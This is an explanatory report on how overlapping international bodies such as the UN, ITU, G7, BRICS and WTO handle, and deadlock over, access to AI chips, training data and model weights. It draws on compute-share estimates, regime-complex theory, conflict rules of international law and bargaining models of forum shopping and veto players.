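# How overlapping international bodies deadlock over access to AI chips, data and models

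## What does access to frontier AI mean, and who controls it now?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one takes enormous amounts of computing power and data, and only a handful of companies, most of them American, can do it. Governments elsewhere want their hospitals, universities and firms to be able to use these models, and many also want a share of the computing power and data needed to build them. They raise this at the United Nations, at AI summits and in smaller groups of states, none of which clearly outranks the rest. "Access" in these talks can mean anything from a chatbot account to possession of the model itself, so delegations can all support "access" and still want different things.

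### Compute, data and model weights

Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using a vast set of examples. Running the trained model to answer requests takes up most of the world's compute, according to the *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications.

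Compute is a rival good, meaning that capacity occupied by one user's job isn't available to anyone else. It is also easy to deny people access to it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, in the crudest case by disconnecting the power. A company that rents out compute can therefore withdraw access later, but a company that sells chips mostly can't, because the buyer possesses them after delivery.

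Data here means the text, images, records and expert-written answers that developers train models on. One developer's use of a dataset leaves no less of it for others. An owner can keep a dataset private, but publishing it largely ends that control, because anyone can easily copy the file and the copies remain after the original is removed. Copyright and contract law give some protection, though less across borders. An owner who wants to be able to withdraw access later has to keep the data and let outsiders query it through a controlled interface. Much of what frontier developers train on is already public. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that the scarce part is expert labelling, which is expensive and usually stays in private hands.

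Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run it. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps them and lets others use the model only through a service. Weights are a computer file, so they are as easy to copy as data. Developers can exclude others as long as the file stays on secure machines and nobody steals it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* therefore rates trained models as "medium" on how easily an owner can exclude others, level with data and below compute. A developer cannot effectively reverse an open release, because downloaded copies keep working after hosting sites take the file down, and running one copy may take only a few dozen chips.

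Using a closed model doesn't use up its weights, but access to it is still rival, because each answer takes chip time that other users then can't have. Promising access to a closed model therefore partly means promising compute.

### From using a model to holding it

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six ways a developer can release a model: fully closed, staged release, hosted use, access through the cloud or an API (which lets other software send requests to the model), downloadable weights, and full openness. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that release alone is not enough, because people also need hardware, skills and a model that works in their language. Governments bargain over chips as well as models, so a slightly different order is more useful for them: using a model through a service, testing it before release, renting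 compute, owning chips, and holding weights.

Suppose a health ministry wants a model that answers nurses' questions in Amharic, a language of Ethiopia.

The cheapest route is to use a model as a service. The ministry needs an internet connection, some software and a budget, and the developer supplies the chips. In early 2025 OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to GPT-4 and $30 per million returned, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek charged at most $0.27 and $1.10 for v3. But the model must already support Amharic, and of the four leading models that Solaiman and colleagues compared at that time, only DeepSeek v3 listed it. Newer models have replaced all four, so the ministry would have to check each new model's language support. It would also be sending sensitive questions to an outside company, which could block its account at any time or change the model without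 notice. Researchers call this arrangement structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes it as a developer offering a capability through an interface it controls so that it can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access.

Testing a model before release requires people more than money. The developer has to give outsiders early access, and the ministry has to find clinicians who write Amharic well and can spot a wrong dosage. These testers would only need to question the model through an ordinary interface, whereas research on a model's inner workings often requires the weights. Testing lets the ministry report errors before launch but gives it no right to use the model afterwards.

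With rented compute, the ministry can run an open-weight model on its own terms. How much it must rent depends on the language again. DeepSeek v3, whose weights are open, runs on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, did not list Amharic, so the ministry would first have to train it further on Amharic medical text, a step known as fine-tuning. The memory requirements show the difference:

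- The model has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each they fill 810 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 chip holds 80, so loading the model takes 11 chips. Room for long inputs brings that to 12.
- Fine-tuning all the weights takes 3.25 terabytes, which is the memory of about 41 such chips. Narrower methods need much less, sometimes at a cost in quality.

At this level the ministry also needs engineers and a body of medical text in Amharic, and the cloud company can still close the account. Some governments subsidise computing time for their own researchers and firms; the ITU lists schemes in the United States, Britain and India.

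If the ministry owns its chips, it doesn't have to rent them from another company. Eight H200s cost about $256,000 in early 2025, not including servers, electricity, cooling and staff. In return, the ministry gets privacy and a model version that stays the same until the ministry changes it. It still needs a willing seller, and may need a licence from the seller's government under an export control, a national rule requiring permission to supply a technology to foreigners.

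Holding open weights costs almost nothing because the ministry only has to download a file and accept a licence. To hold the weights of a closed frontier model, it would need the developer's consent and security good enough to prevent theft. Training a rival model from scratch is out of the question for a health ministry and for most states. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. A ministry does not have to gain these forms of access in order. It can hold open weights and rent everything else, or own many chips but have no good Amharic model to run on them.

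### How compute is divided

Most public figures on who has compute come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Its figures differ because they measure different things. *Geopolitics of AI* has the newest figures by country, and an older Epoch AI count covers known clusters of chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) assigns chips to the companies that own them, and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what the leading developers use.

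| What the estimate measures | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country where new compute ended up | 2022 to mid-2026 | Customs records and domestic production data | US 72%, China about 10% |
| Country where known clusters stand | May 2025 | List of individual clusters | US about 75%, China 15% |
| Companies that own the chips | End of 2025 | Chip sales, company disclosures, analysts' estimates | Five US companies 71%, all Chinese companies just over 5% |
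| Developers that use the chips | December 2025 | Power disclosures, financial filings, study of data centres | OpenAI 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58m, Anthropic 1.19m, Meta 1.00m, SpaceXAI 0.62m |

The H100-equivalent is a unit for comparing the computing power of different chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a chip's value in this unit is its peak speed at a standard kind of calculation divided by that of Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100s. Peak speed is only a rough guide to how useful a chip is in practice.

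*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the customs method works because Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips, so shipments can be traced. China's share is about 18% by number of chips, but it relies more on weaker chips. The American share of new compute has been rising. *Chart of the Week*, a Banyan Hill investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch's series, puts it at 60 to 63% a year for 2022 to 2024, about 72% for 2025 and 78% for the first half of 2026.

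The method changed between the two Chinese country figures, 15% and then 10%, so they don't show a decline. The cluster list is also very incomplete. A chart for October 2025 in Abecassis and colleagues shows about 1.4 million H100-equivalents for the United States, China and the rest of the G7 together, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. Because the list is so incomplete, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound.

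The ownership estimate is also uncertain because it leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all Chinese compute. Adding the median would raise the Chinese share from 5% to about 8%, which still leaves China far behind.

There is less evidence for other countries' shares. Abecassis and colleagues put the European Union at 5% in November 2025, based on the cluster data. In October 2026 a Hindi-language explainer from ABP Live, an Indian news outlet, put India at 1.6%, though this press figure is best treated as approximate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so all these shares quickly go out of date.

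Ownership is at least as concentrated among companies as among countries. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63% of the total in early 2024 and 71% by the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. The five developers in the table used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, around a third of the world total. That fits Epoch AI's judgement in May 2026 that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. The ranking at the top is uncertain, since the 90% interval for OpenAI (1.25 to 2.19 million) lies within the one for Google DeepMind (1.01 to 2.55 million).

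None of these numbers measures what a government can command. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can rent many of these machines from abroad. Liu and Turobov (2026) argue in *AI supply chain country report* that neither a company's nationality nor the location of an activity establishes government control on its own. Swiss companies have links to nine recorded positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies have links to one position, while Vietnam hosts four. In Abu Dhabi, the local company G42 is to build a planned five-gigawatt campus that several American companies are to help operate, so the host state, the operators and the government that licenses the chips would each have some control over the same machines.

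Control is more concentrated further up the supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. A state can therefore matter a great deal in talks about compute even if it hosts no large data centres.

### Deadlock and coordination

Coordination here means an arrangement among states that changes who gets chips, data or models, or on what terms. It can restrict access as well as expand it, so a pact among chip-producing states to refuse a buyer counts. A company's price cut does not count, even if it helps users more than any treaty would, and neither does a licensing decision that one government makes alone.

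Deadlock means that talks end without a decision on the resource at issue, even if they produce a statement or a further meeting. Such talks count as deadlocked because, until there is a deal, the ministry has the same supplier, the same price and the same risk of losing its account. This definition is strict, and diplomats might object to it because a statement can help bring about a later deal.

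Sometimes delegations go home without agreeing on a text, which everybody recognises as failure. Sometimes they adopt a text that commits nobody to anything, such as a declaration in favour of affordable compute that names no supplier, quantity or date. This still leaves access to chips deadlocked, though news reports may treat it as a success.

A decision moved to another body is the hardest outcome to classify. Suppose a conference refers the question of computing time for poorer countries to a technical agency. The conference has deadlocked, but the issue may not have, because the agency may settle it within a year or pass it on again. An observer who watches only the conference will record a failure even if the agency later reaches a deal. Counting each referral as progress may instead produce a series of recorded successes while no country receives any computing time.

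## Which international bodies claim a say, and does any outrank the others?

A conference can refer a question elsewhere only if another body will take it, and many bodies will take questions about AI. UN agencies, clubs of rich countries, BRICS and a European human-rights organisation have all issued texts on AI since 2019. None of them can give orders to the rest. Political scientists call such a set of institutions a regime complex, a term that comes from a long dispute over seeds.

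### What a regime complex is

*The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) defines a regime complex as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". Different groups of states write agreements in different places on partly the same subjects. If two agreements conflict, no agreed ranking settles which one applies.

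Their example was plant genetic resources, which are seeds, plant extracts and the genes in them. For centuries anyone could take a small sample of a plant and breed from it. Biotechnology then made genes valuable, so companies wanted patents on the products they developed and developing countries wanted control over their wild plants. No single negotiation covered all of this. Developing countries dominated the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), and in 1983 they used it to declare all these resources the common heritage of mankind. The United States pursued stronger patent rules in the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), where it could offer access to its market in return. Developing countries also got their demand for a share of the benefits into the 1992 biodiversity convention, which had begun as a conservation treaty.

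The WTO and the biodiversity convention had broadly the same members, yet their rules partly contradicted each other. Trade and finance ministers dominated the WTO, while environment ministers dominated the convention, so the same government could support both sets of rules. In the early 2000s the FAO produced a treaty to clear up some of the contradictions.

Raustiala and Victor used this history to explore four conjectures about regime complexes. First, older rules always limit what negotiators can write. Second, states go forum shopping, taking an issue to whichever body is likeliest to give them what they want. Third, contradictions build up where two agreements meet. Fourth, negotiators can't reconcile everything in advance, so they adopt vague rules and leave governments to work out the meaning later. The evidence comes from one case, and they did not offer it as a full theory. Overlap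 may also help to stall talks, but the term "regime complex" applies whether an arrangement works well or badly.

The description fits AI fairly well. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed studying AI governance in these terms. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) called the existing set of institutions a weak regime complex and wanted to strengthen it. The Carnegie Endowment, in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), expected several institutions to divide four jobs between them: scientific assessment, common standards, collective security and wider access to AI.

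Much of the conflict over seeds was between binding treaties, whereas the international commitments on AI are mostly soft law, meaning texts that states endorse without a legal duty to carry them out. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that companies and civil society take part in global AI governance but states still make the decisions. Abbott and Faude (2021) argue more generally that a mix of different types of institution now handles most issues in world politics, and that formal bodies of states are only part of that mix.

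### What each body can do about access

An international body could affect who gets chips, data or models by spending money, by licensing or blocking supply, or by setting standards that suppliers and buyers have to meet. It could also bring governments together, but all the bodies in the table can do that, so the table covers only the other powers.

| Body | Who belongs | Money | Supply | Standards and rules |
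|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All UN members | The UN's own budget | None | Recommendations |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, five with a veto | None | Could order an embargo | Binding decisions on peace and security |
| ITU | Nearly all states | Training and small projects | None over AI chips or models | Voluntary technical standards for AI |
| UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency | Nearly all states | Advice and training | None | Non-binding recommendation on AI ethics |
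| OECD, with the Global Partnership on AI | Mostly advanced economies | Research and policy advice | None | Non-binding principles |
| G7 | Seven large, rich democracies | Whatever members pledge | Only through members' own licences | Voluntary code for AI developers |
| BRICS | Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and newer members | Loans from a bank its founders set up | Only through members' own licences | Joint statements |
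| WTO | Most trading economies | Training for poorer members | Can rule against export restrictions, with a security exception | Binding trade rules |
| Council of Europe | European states; outsiders may join its AI treaty | Little for AI access | None | Treaty on AI, human rights and democracy |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | A small group of governments | None | None | Shared methods for testing models |

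The supply column is nearly empty because national governments issue export licences and companies choose their customers. The Security Council is the main formal exception. It can order every UN member to stop supplying a country, but the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, can each veto such an order. An embargo also only takes access away, so it would not provide chips to the health ministry that wants a model in Amharic.

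International bodies are a little better placed to provide money. The UN's regular budget is roughly $3.5 billion a year, so the $1.1 billion that Abecassis and colleagues projected for the leading training run of 2026 would use up almost a third of it. The UN could more easily afford to help a ministry run an existing model, which can take as few as eight chips. Development banks can lend much more, and the World Bank or the New Development Bank, which the BRICS countries founded, could finance a whole data centre. But the borrower would have to repay the loan, and would still need a company willing to sell the chips and a government willing to license them.

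Standards affect access less directly. If a supplier adopted a test designed by the AI safety institutes as a condition for handing over model weights, a country that passed it would have a stronger case for access. The EU has more power inside its own territory because its AI Act is binding law. Regulators can use the Act to keep a non-compliant model off the European market, but they can't use it to make a foreign developer offer a model there.

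Even the UN has no clear chain of command. The ITU and UNESCO have their own founding treaties, member states and budgets. The General Assembly can make recommendations to them, but it can't order the ITU to buy computing time for poor countries. In 2025 the Assembly set up two bodies of its own, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel, alongside the agencies already working on AI.

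Membership doesn't match control of the supply chain either. Among the bodies in the table, only the WTO has Taiwan as a member. A UN agreement on sharing chips would therefore leave out the economy that makes nearly all the leading ones, although the US would still have much of the say over where they go through its export controls.

Many other governments belong to several of these bodies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers the EU and countries such as Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea. Fourteen of the twenty belong to the Global Partnership on AI and sixteen to the Friends of the Hiroshima Process, a wider group that supports the G7's work on AI, so at least ten must belong to both. The overlap is probably smaller among states in general, because the twenty were chosen partly for their participation in international AI governance.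 Natorski notes that only a few states take an active and continuous part in the most significant AI bodies.

There were already many forums in 2023, but *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) found that existing institutions performed only a limited number of the functions that advanced AI might require. One of its four models for filling the gaps, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would have promoted access to the technology.

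### What the larger mappings find

*The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, by Johannes Geith, a political scientist at Stockholm University, uses a dataset of international AI institutions covering 2015 to 2024. It describes the field's scale, diversity, density (roughly, how closely institutions overlap) and hierarchy (whether some rank above others). In a 2025 paper, Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than a hundred institutions. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, call that paper the first systematic analysis of the AI regime complex. According to their summary, it found no hierarchy among the institutions, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labour by function.

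No body formally outranks the others, but some can still carry more weight. Raustiala and Victor make the same distinction about seeds, where the WTO may matter more politically than the biodiversity convention but the two are legally equal. The concentration in Europe is striking because Europe has so little of the world's compute, so hosting or joining AI forums evidently doesn't bring chips.

The weak division of labour falls short of the Carnegie Endowment's hope that different institutions would take on different jobs. If several bodies do similar work, a government looking for compute can't tell from their mandates which one to approach. The finding that the division is weak may be out of date, because the data end in 2024 and governments have created more bodies since then. Geith (2026), in *The AI governance regime complex*, still describes the arrangements as new and partially overlapping.

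Geith maps how institutions relate to each other. Guey and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, studied what the institutions stand for. They coded fifteen institutions and agreements, including WAICO, which was still a Chinese proposal at the time. Each had to be international, contain at least one explicit commitment on AI governance and be among the most prominent of its type. The team also made sure to include Western-led bodies, universal bodies, regional strategies from the Global South and Chinese-led initiatives.

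For each one they read a public founding text and scored its emphasis on a set of principles as 0, 0.5 or 1. Five of these principles go into an orientation index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index can range from −2 to +3. The EU AI Act scores −2, so it must have full marks for rights and safety and zero for the other three components. Separate scores cover breadth of membership (0 to 1), emphasis on closing the global AI divide (0 to 2) and formalisation (0 to 5), with one formalisation point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

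| Institution or agreement | Entry rule | Orientation | Breadth | Closing the divide | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (proposed) | Open to all | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | Open to all | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | Regional | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Open to all | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
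| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | Open to all | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| ASEAN guide (South-East Asia) | Regional | 0.0 | 0.33 | 1 | 2 |
| Seoul summit declaration | Club | −0.5 | 0.55 | 1 | 2 |
| Bletchley summit declaration | Club | −1.0 | 0.60 | 0 | 2 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 |
| OECD principles | Capability | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
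| G7 Hiroshima process | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 | 5 |

Of the fifteen entries, only the eight led by Western states score below zero. The four that require shared values all lean towards rights and safety. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a gap, because no established organisation combines membership open to any state with an agenda built on sovereignty and development. The only entry in their sample that combines the two is China's own 2023 initiative, which is a declaration rather than an organisation.

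UNESCO is a problem for this claim because it is open to all, gets the top score for closing the divide and has an orientation of +1.0. Adding half a point on a single principle, the smallest step in the coding, would put it level with China's 2023 initiative. The index also has three positive terms and two negative ones, so a text that fully emphasised all five principles would score +1 and appear to favour sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that other readers might score some cases differently, and they did not formally test whether independent coders would agree.

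The sample is also too small and hand-picked to show how common each type of body is. The team chose cases to represent each bloc, so a contrast between blocs partly results from the selection. Some entries are closely related. Bletchley and Seoul belong to one series of summits, and WAICO is meant to turn the 2023 initiative into an organisation. The sample leaves out the ITU, the G20 and the development banks, all of which work on development. Guey and colleagues argue that such bodies would score near the centre, but they did not score them. The scores also don't measure power over access. For example, a body gets the same point for a budget that can pay for a conference as for one that can pay for a data centre.

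### What the law offers when bodies conflict

International law has several rules for states whose obligations conflict. The best known is Article 103 of the United Nations Charter, under which a member's Charter obligations prevail if they conflict with its obligations under any other international agreement. This is the closest thing the UN has to a ranking. A Security Council embargo on chips would override a treaty in which one state had promised to supply them to another. A General Assembly resolution in favour of fair access would not override such a treaty, because it is a recommendation and creates no obligation.

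For other conflicts, lawyers start with the conclusions in *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The Commission advises first interpreting the rules, where possible, so that a state can comply with all of them. If that fails, a more specific rule generally takes priority over a general one, so a treaty on AI chips would usually take priority over a broad trade treaty on a question about chips. A later treaty can also replace an earlier one on the same subject, but only between states that have joined both. If the United States joined a new chip treaty and India did not, their older agreements would still govern their dealings with each other.

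These two rules can conflict when the older treaty is the more specific one. The Commission says that which rule prevails depends on context. Raustiala and Victor call the rules vague in application and report substantial controversy over the results.

Negotiators can try to prevent the problem with a savings clause, which leaves rights under another agreement untouched. They fought hard over one in the Biosafety Protocol, which covers trade in genetically engineered goods, because some governments wanted to protect WTO rules from the protocol. Raustiala and Victor noted in 2004 that lawyers still disagreed about whether such clauses work.

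All of these methods rank rules, but they don't settle which institution outranks another. The Commission deliberately left that question to the institutions themselves. Koskenniemi (2006), who chaired its study group, discusses Article 103 together with peremptory norms, which no treaty may override. The ban on torture is one such norm, but none gives a country a right to AI chips.

Suppose the health ministry finds a company willing to sell it chips, but the company's government refuses a licence. The ministry's diplomats could cite the UNESCO recommendation and the BRICS statement, both of which emphasise closing the divide. The other government could cite the G7's concern for safety. Neither side would be citing a duty to sell or to refuse, so no legal obligations would conflict. The Council of Europe convention binds states that ratify it, but it covers AI's effects on human rights,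 democracy and the rule of law, not the allocation of chips.

Governments can still link voluntary texts without ranking them. For example, Brookings says in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* that the reporting framework from the G7's Hiroshima process can connect to the transparency duties in the EU AI Act. Links like this could save companies from reporting the same thing twice. They may also make it easier for a supplier to check whether a customer meets its conditions, though the supplier still decides whether to sell.

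Binding rules are most likely to matter in trade law. WTO rules generally forbid members from restricting exports, so a government could challenge another's chip controls at the WTO. But the rules make an exception for national security, which is how governments usually justify such controls. A government that loses a case can also block the ruling by appealing it, because the WTO's appeals body has not had enough judges to hear cases since December 2019.

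## Why can overlapping bodies stall a deal that all sides would gain from?

Governments can fail to reach an agreement that all of them would prefer to no agreement. Usually several versions are possible, and each favours some governments over others. A government that turns down its second choice today may get its first choice next year. Turning down an offer looks even safer when several bodies could settle the question, because a government that dislikes the terms in one body can hope for better terms in another.

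### Holding out for better terms

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that in almost every international agreement, states first have to bargain over the terms and then enforce them. Political scientists had previously separated problems where states mainly had to settle on a common standard, such as air traffic rules, from those where they had to stop each other from cheating, such as arms limits. In Fearon's account, what states expect from enforcement affects how they bargain.

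His model has two states and two possible deals. Both states prefer either deal to no deal, but they have different favourites. Each state decides how long to hold out, and the first to give in gets the deal it likes less. While they hold out, both go without the benefits of cooperation. Game theorists call this a war of attrition.

Put the possible terms on a scale from 0 to 1. One state's favourite deal is at x and the other's is at y, with x the larger number. The states' yearly costs of having no agreement are c₁ and c₂, and r is the rate at which their leaders discount the future. If neither side gives in at the very start, the average wait is:

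wait = (x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

In Fearon's example, a state gets 1 from the deal it prefers and 0 from the other, having no agreement costs each state 5, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. Compared with having no agreement, the better deal is worth only 20% more than the worse one, yet the average wait is a year, and the chance of settling within that year is 63%. At a discount rate of 5%, the average wait doubles to two years. If the rate stays at 10% but the cost of having no agreement falls from 5 to 2, the average wait is two and a half years.

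Earlier theorists held that states cooperate more easily when they care about the future (when they have a low discount rate), since a state that cheats today can expect retaliation tomorrow. Fearon agrees that this makes deals easier to enforce, but argues that it also makes states bargain harder, because good terms are worth more when they will last. His model implies that states should find it easier to agree on how to share out one generation of chips, which will be obsolete in a few years, than on permanent rules for who may buy chips.

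In a second version of the model, neither state knows how much the other loses from delay. The state that loses less holds out longer. Saying that it can wait would achieve little, because a state that was losing a lot would say the same. Waiting is how it shows that its losses are small, so some delay can occur even if both sides behave sensibly.

The model also gives a reason for vague agreements. If states don't expect to be able to check each other's compliance, they gain nothing by bargaining seriously over terms. Fearon expects them instead to discuss monitoring, sign something vague for political reasons, or not negotiate at all. An AI declaration that commits nobody to anything may therefore come from governments that nearly agree on the terms but doubt that anyone could enforce them.

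The model's main weakness is its assumption that only two deals are possible. In standard models where states can split the gains any way they like and know each other's costs, they agree immediately. If each state's costs are private, long delays are possible but not inevitable. Fearon also notes that talks drag on for more ordinary reasons, such as technical complexity and the time it takes to build support at home.

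### Two forums and one deal

There are no institutions in that model. The following illustration, with invented numbers, adds two of them.

Suppliers and recipients of AI chips can make a deal worth 100 in total. If forum A sets the terms, suppliers get 70 and recipients get 30. If forum B sets them, suppliers get 40 and recipients get 60. The two sides could instead agree today on any split. If they don't, both expect one of the forums to set the terms later. Suppliers believe the chance that it will be A is p, and recipients believe the chance that it will be B is q.

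Suppliers therefore expect 70p + 40(1 − p), which simplifies to 40 + 30p. Recipients expect 60q + 30(1 − q), or 30 + 30q. A later gain is worth less than one today, so each side multiplies its figure by a discount d. A deal today has to give both sides at least what they expect from waiting, so one exists only if:

d × (70 + 30(p + q)) ≤ 100

| Case | d | p | q | Suppliers' value of waiting | Recipients' value of waiting | Total | Result |
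|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides very confident | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 57.6 | 48.6 | 106.2 | Talks stall |
| Both sides less confident | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.2 | 43.2 | 95.4 | A deal exists |
| Everyone agrees that A ranks first | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 63.0 | 27.0 | 90.0 | A deal exists |
| Very confident, but delay costs more | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51.2 | 43.2 | 94.4 | A deal exists |

In the first case, each side is 80% sure that its own forum will prevail. They can't both be right, but they may have different information, and there is no agreed ranking of the forums to settle the question. Suppliers won't take less than 57.6 and recipients won't take less than 48.6. Together that is 106.2, more than the 100 they have to divide, so no split satisfies both. In the second case, any split that gives suppliers between 52.2 and 56.8 leaves both sides better off than waiting.

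An agreed ranking of the forums makes p + q equal 1. Waiting is then worth 100d in total, which is always less than 100, so this cause of delay disappears. An agreed coin toss between the forums would have the same effect, because the two sides only need to expect the same thing. But if A ranks first, recipients might have to settle for as little as 27, so they have good reason to oppose that ranking, and states could end up fighting over it as hard as they fought over the chips.

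Making the forums more alike would also help. If A gave a 60–40 split and B a 50–50 split, the confident parties in the first case would value waiting at a total of 95.4, which is low enough that both could accept a deal.

Now suppose that suppliers can get 75 without an agreement by selling the same chips at home, and that recipients can get 30 by running open-weight models on rented compute. These outside options add up to 105, so no split of a deal worth 100 satisfies both sides. Ranking the forums, merging them or abolishing one would not produce a deal. The two sides would need a deal worth at least 105, or outside options that add up to no more than 100.

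From outside, this looks like the first case, because in both the delegations meet and go home without a deal. Fearon quotes a warning from another political scientist, Kenneth Oye, that observers should check whether states had any mutual interest before asking why they failed to realise it. Fearon adds that in many of the arms, trade and finance talks scholars have studied, failing to agree hurt the states involved, which suggests that they did have something to gain.

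### Why forum shopping favours strong states

The two sides in the illustration have equal chances of getting their way, but in practice strong states are usually better at forum shopping. Benvenisti and Downs argue in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that powerful states benefit from the fragmentation of international law and have partly created it on purpose.

Part of their argument is that weak states have few chances to trade votes. These states are numerous and have very different economies, so they rarely all want the same thing on a single issue. In a national parliament, small groups get round this by supporting each other's demands. A government that cares about chips could likewise back another's demand on farm exports in return for support on chips, but only in a body that deals with both subjects. Few international bodies cover such a wide range.

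The other part concerns leaving. A powerful state can move to a friendlier body, or threaten to, if it doesn't get its way. Weaker states can make the same threat but have much less leverage. Benvenisti and Downs describe four habits of powerful states that keep the system fragmented:

- They write many narrow agreements instead of a few broad ones.
- They negotiate at one-off or infrequent conferences.
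- They give officials and judges as little independent authority as possible.
- They move elsewhere once a body becomes too responsive to weaker states.

They concede that the early fragmentation after the Second World War was largely accidental, because states founded separate agencies as different problems came up. That makes intent hard to prove, since a deliberately fragmented system would look much like one that grew piecemeal.

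Drezner (2007), in *Regime Proliferation and World Politics*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He accepts that a single institution with clear rules protects weak states, because everyone can see when a strong state breaks the rules. But as more institutions appear, a state can claim to be following whichever rules suit it. In the dispute over genetically modified food, the United States relied on WTO rules that required scientific proof of harm, while the European Union relied on the Biosafety Protocol, which allows precautionary restrictions. Drezner describes the result as a legal deadlock. Strong states also have more lawyers to work through all the rules and more power to enforce a ruling. Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO case against the American ban on offshore internet gambling but could do little to make the United States comply.

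Forum shopping doesn't always cause delay, because a strong enough coalition can use it to force a deal through. Developed countries did this when they took patent rules into the trade talks that created the WTO. They had first failed to get tougher rules in the World Intellectual Property Organization, where every country had one vote (Morse and Keohane, 2014, *Contested multilateralism*). Developing countries gave in at the trade talks because refusing would have shut them out of the new trading system. Delay is more likely when each side has its own forum and neither can make the other follow, as with genetically modified food.

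Strong states sometimes can't leave an international body either. In 2001 the United States and the EU accepted a WTO declaration on access to medicines that neither wanted. Drezner explains that the United States was determined to launch a new trade round after the 11 September attacks, so abandoning the WTO then would have been too damaging. He expected such constraints to be temporary.

### Vetoes inside each body

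After governments have settled on a forum, they still have to reach a decision there. Tsebelis (1995) uses the term "veto player" for anyone whose agreement is needed to change existing policy. Change is harder when there are more veto players, when their positions are further apart, and when each is more united internally. His theory concerns national politics, where the veto players are presidents, parliamentary chambers and parties, but the same reasoning applies to governments in an international body.

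An extra veto player blocks a deal only if its position is far enough from the others'. Suppose governments are negotiating how strictly to inspect data centres, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the current rule is at 5. Each will accept any new rule that is closer to its ideal than 5. A government whose ideal is 8 accepts anything above 5, while one whose ideal is 6 accepts only rules between 5 and 7, so the two can agree on a rule in that range. Adding a third government whose ideal is 7 changes nothing, because it would also accept all of those rules. If the third government's ideal were 4, it would reject every one of them and the rule would stay at 5.

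Overlapping bodies can add vetoes or help states avoid them. If a chip agreement needs approval from both a trade body and a security body, anyone with a veto in either body can block it. If either body can approve it alone, states can choose the one with fewer opponents. Much of the disagreement over fragmentation is about which situation is more common.

Vetoes have a different effect once a common policy exists. Scharpf (1988), in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, compared German federalism with the European Community, the forerunner of the EU. In both systems, central decisions needed the unanimous or nearly unanimous consent of the member governments. He found that small groups of governments tend towards unanimity even where the rules don't require it, because each worries about losing a later vote.

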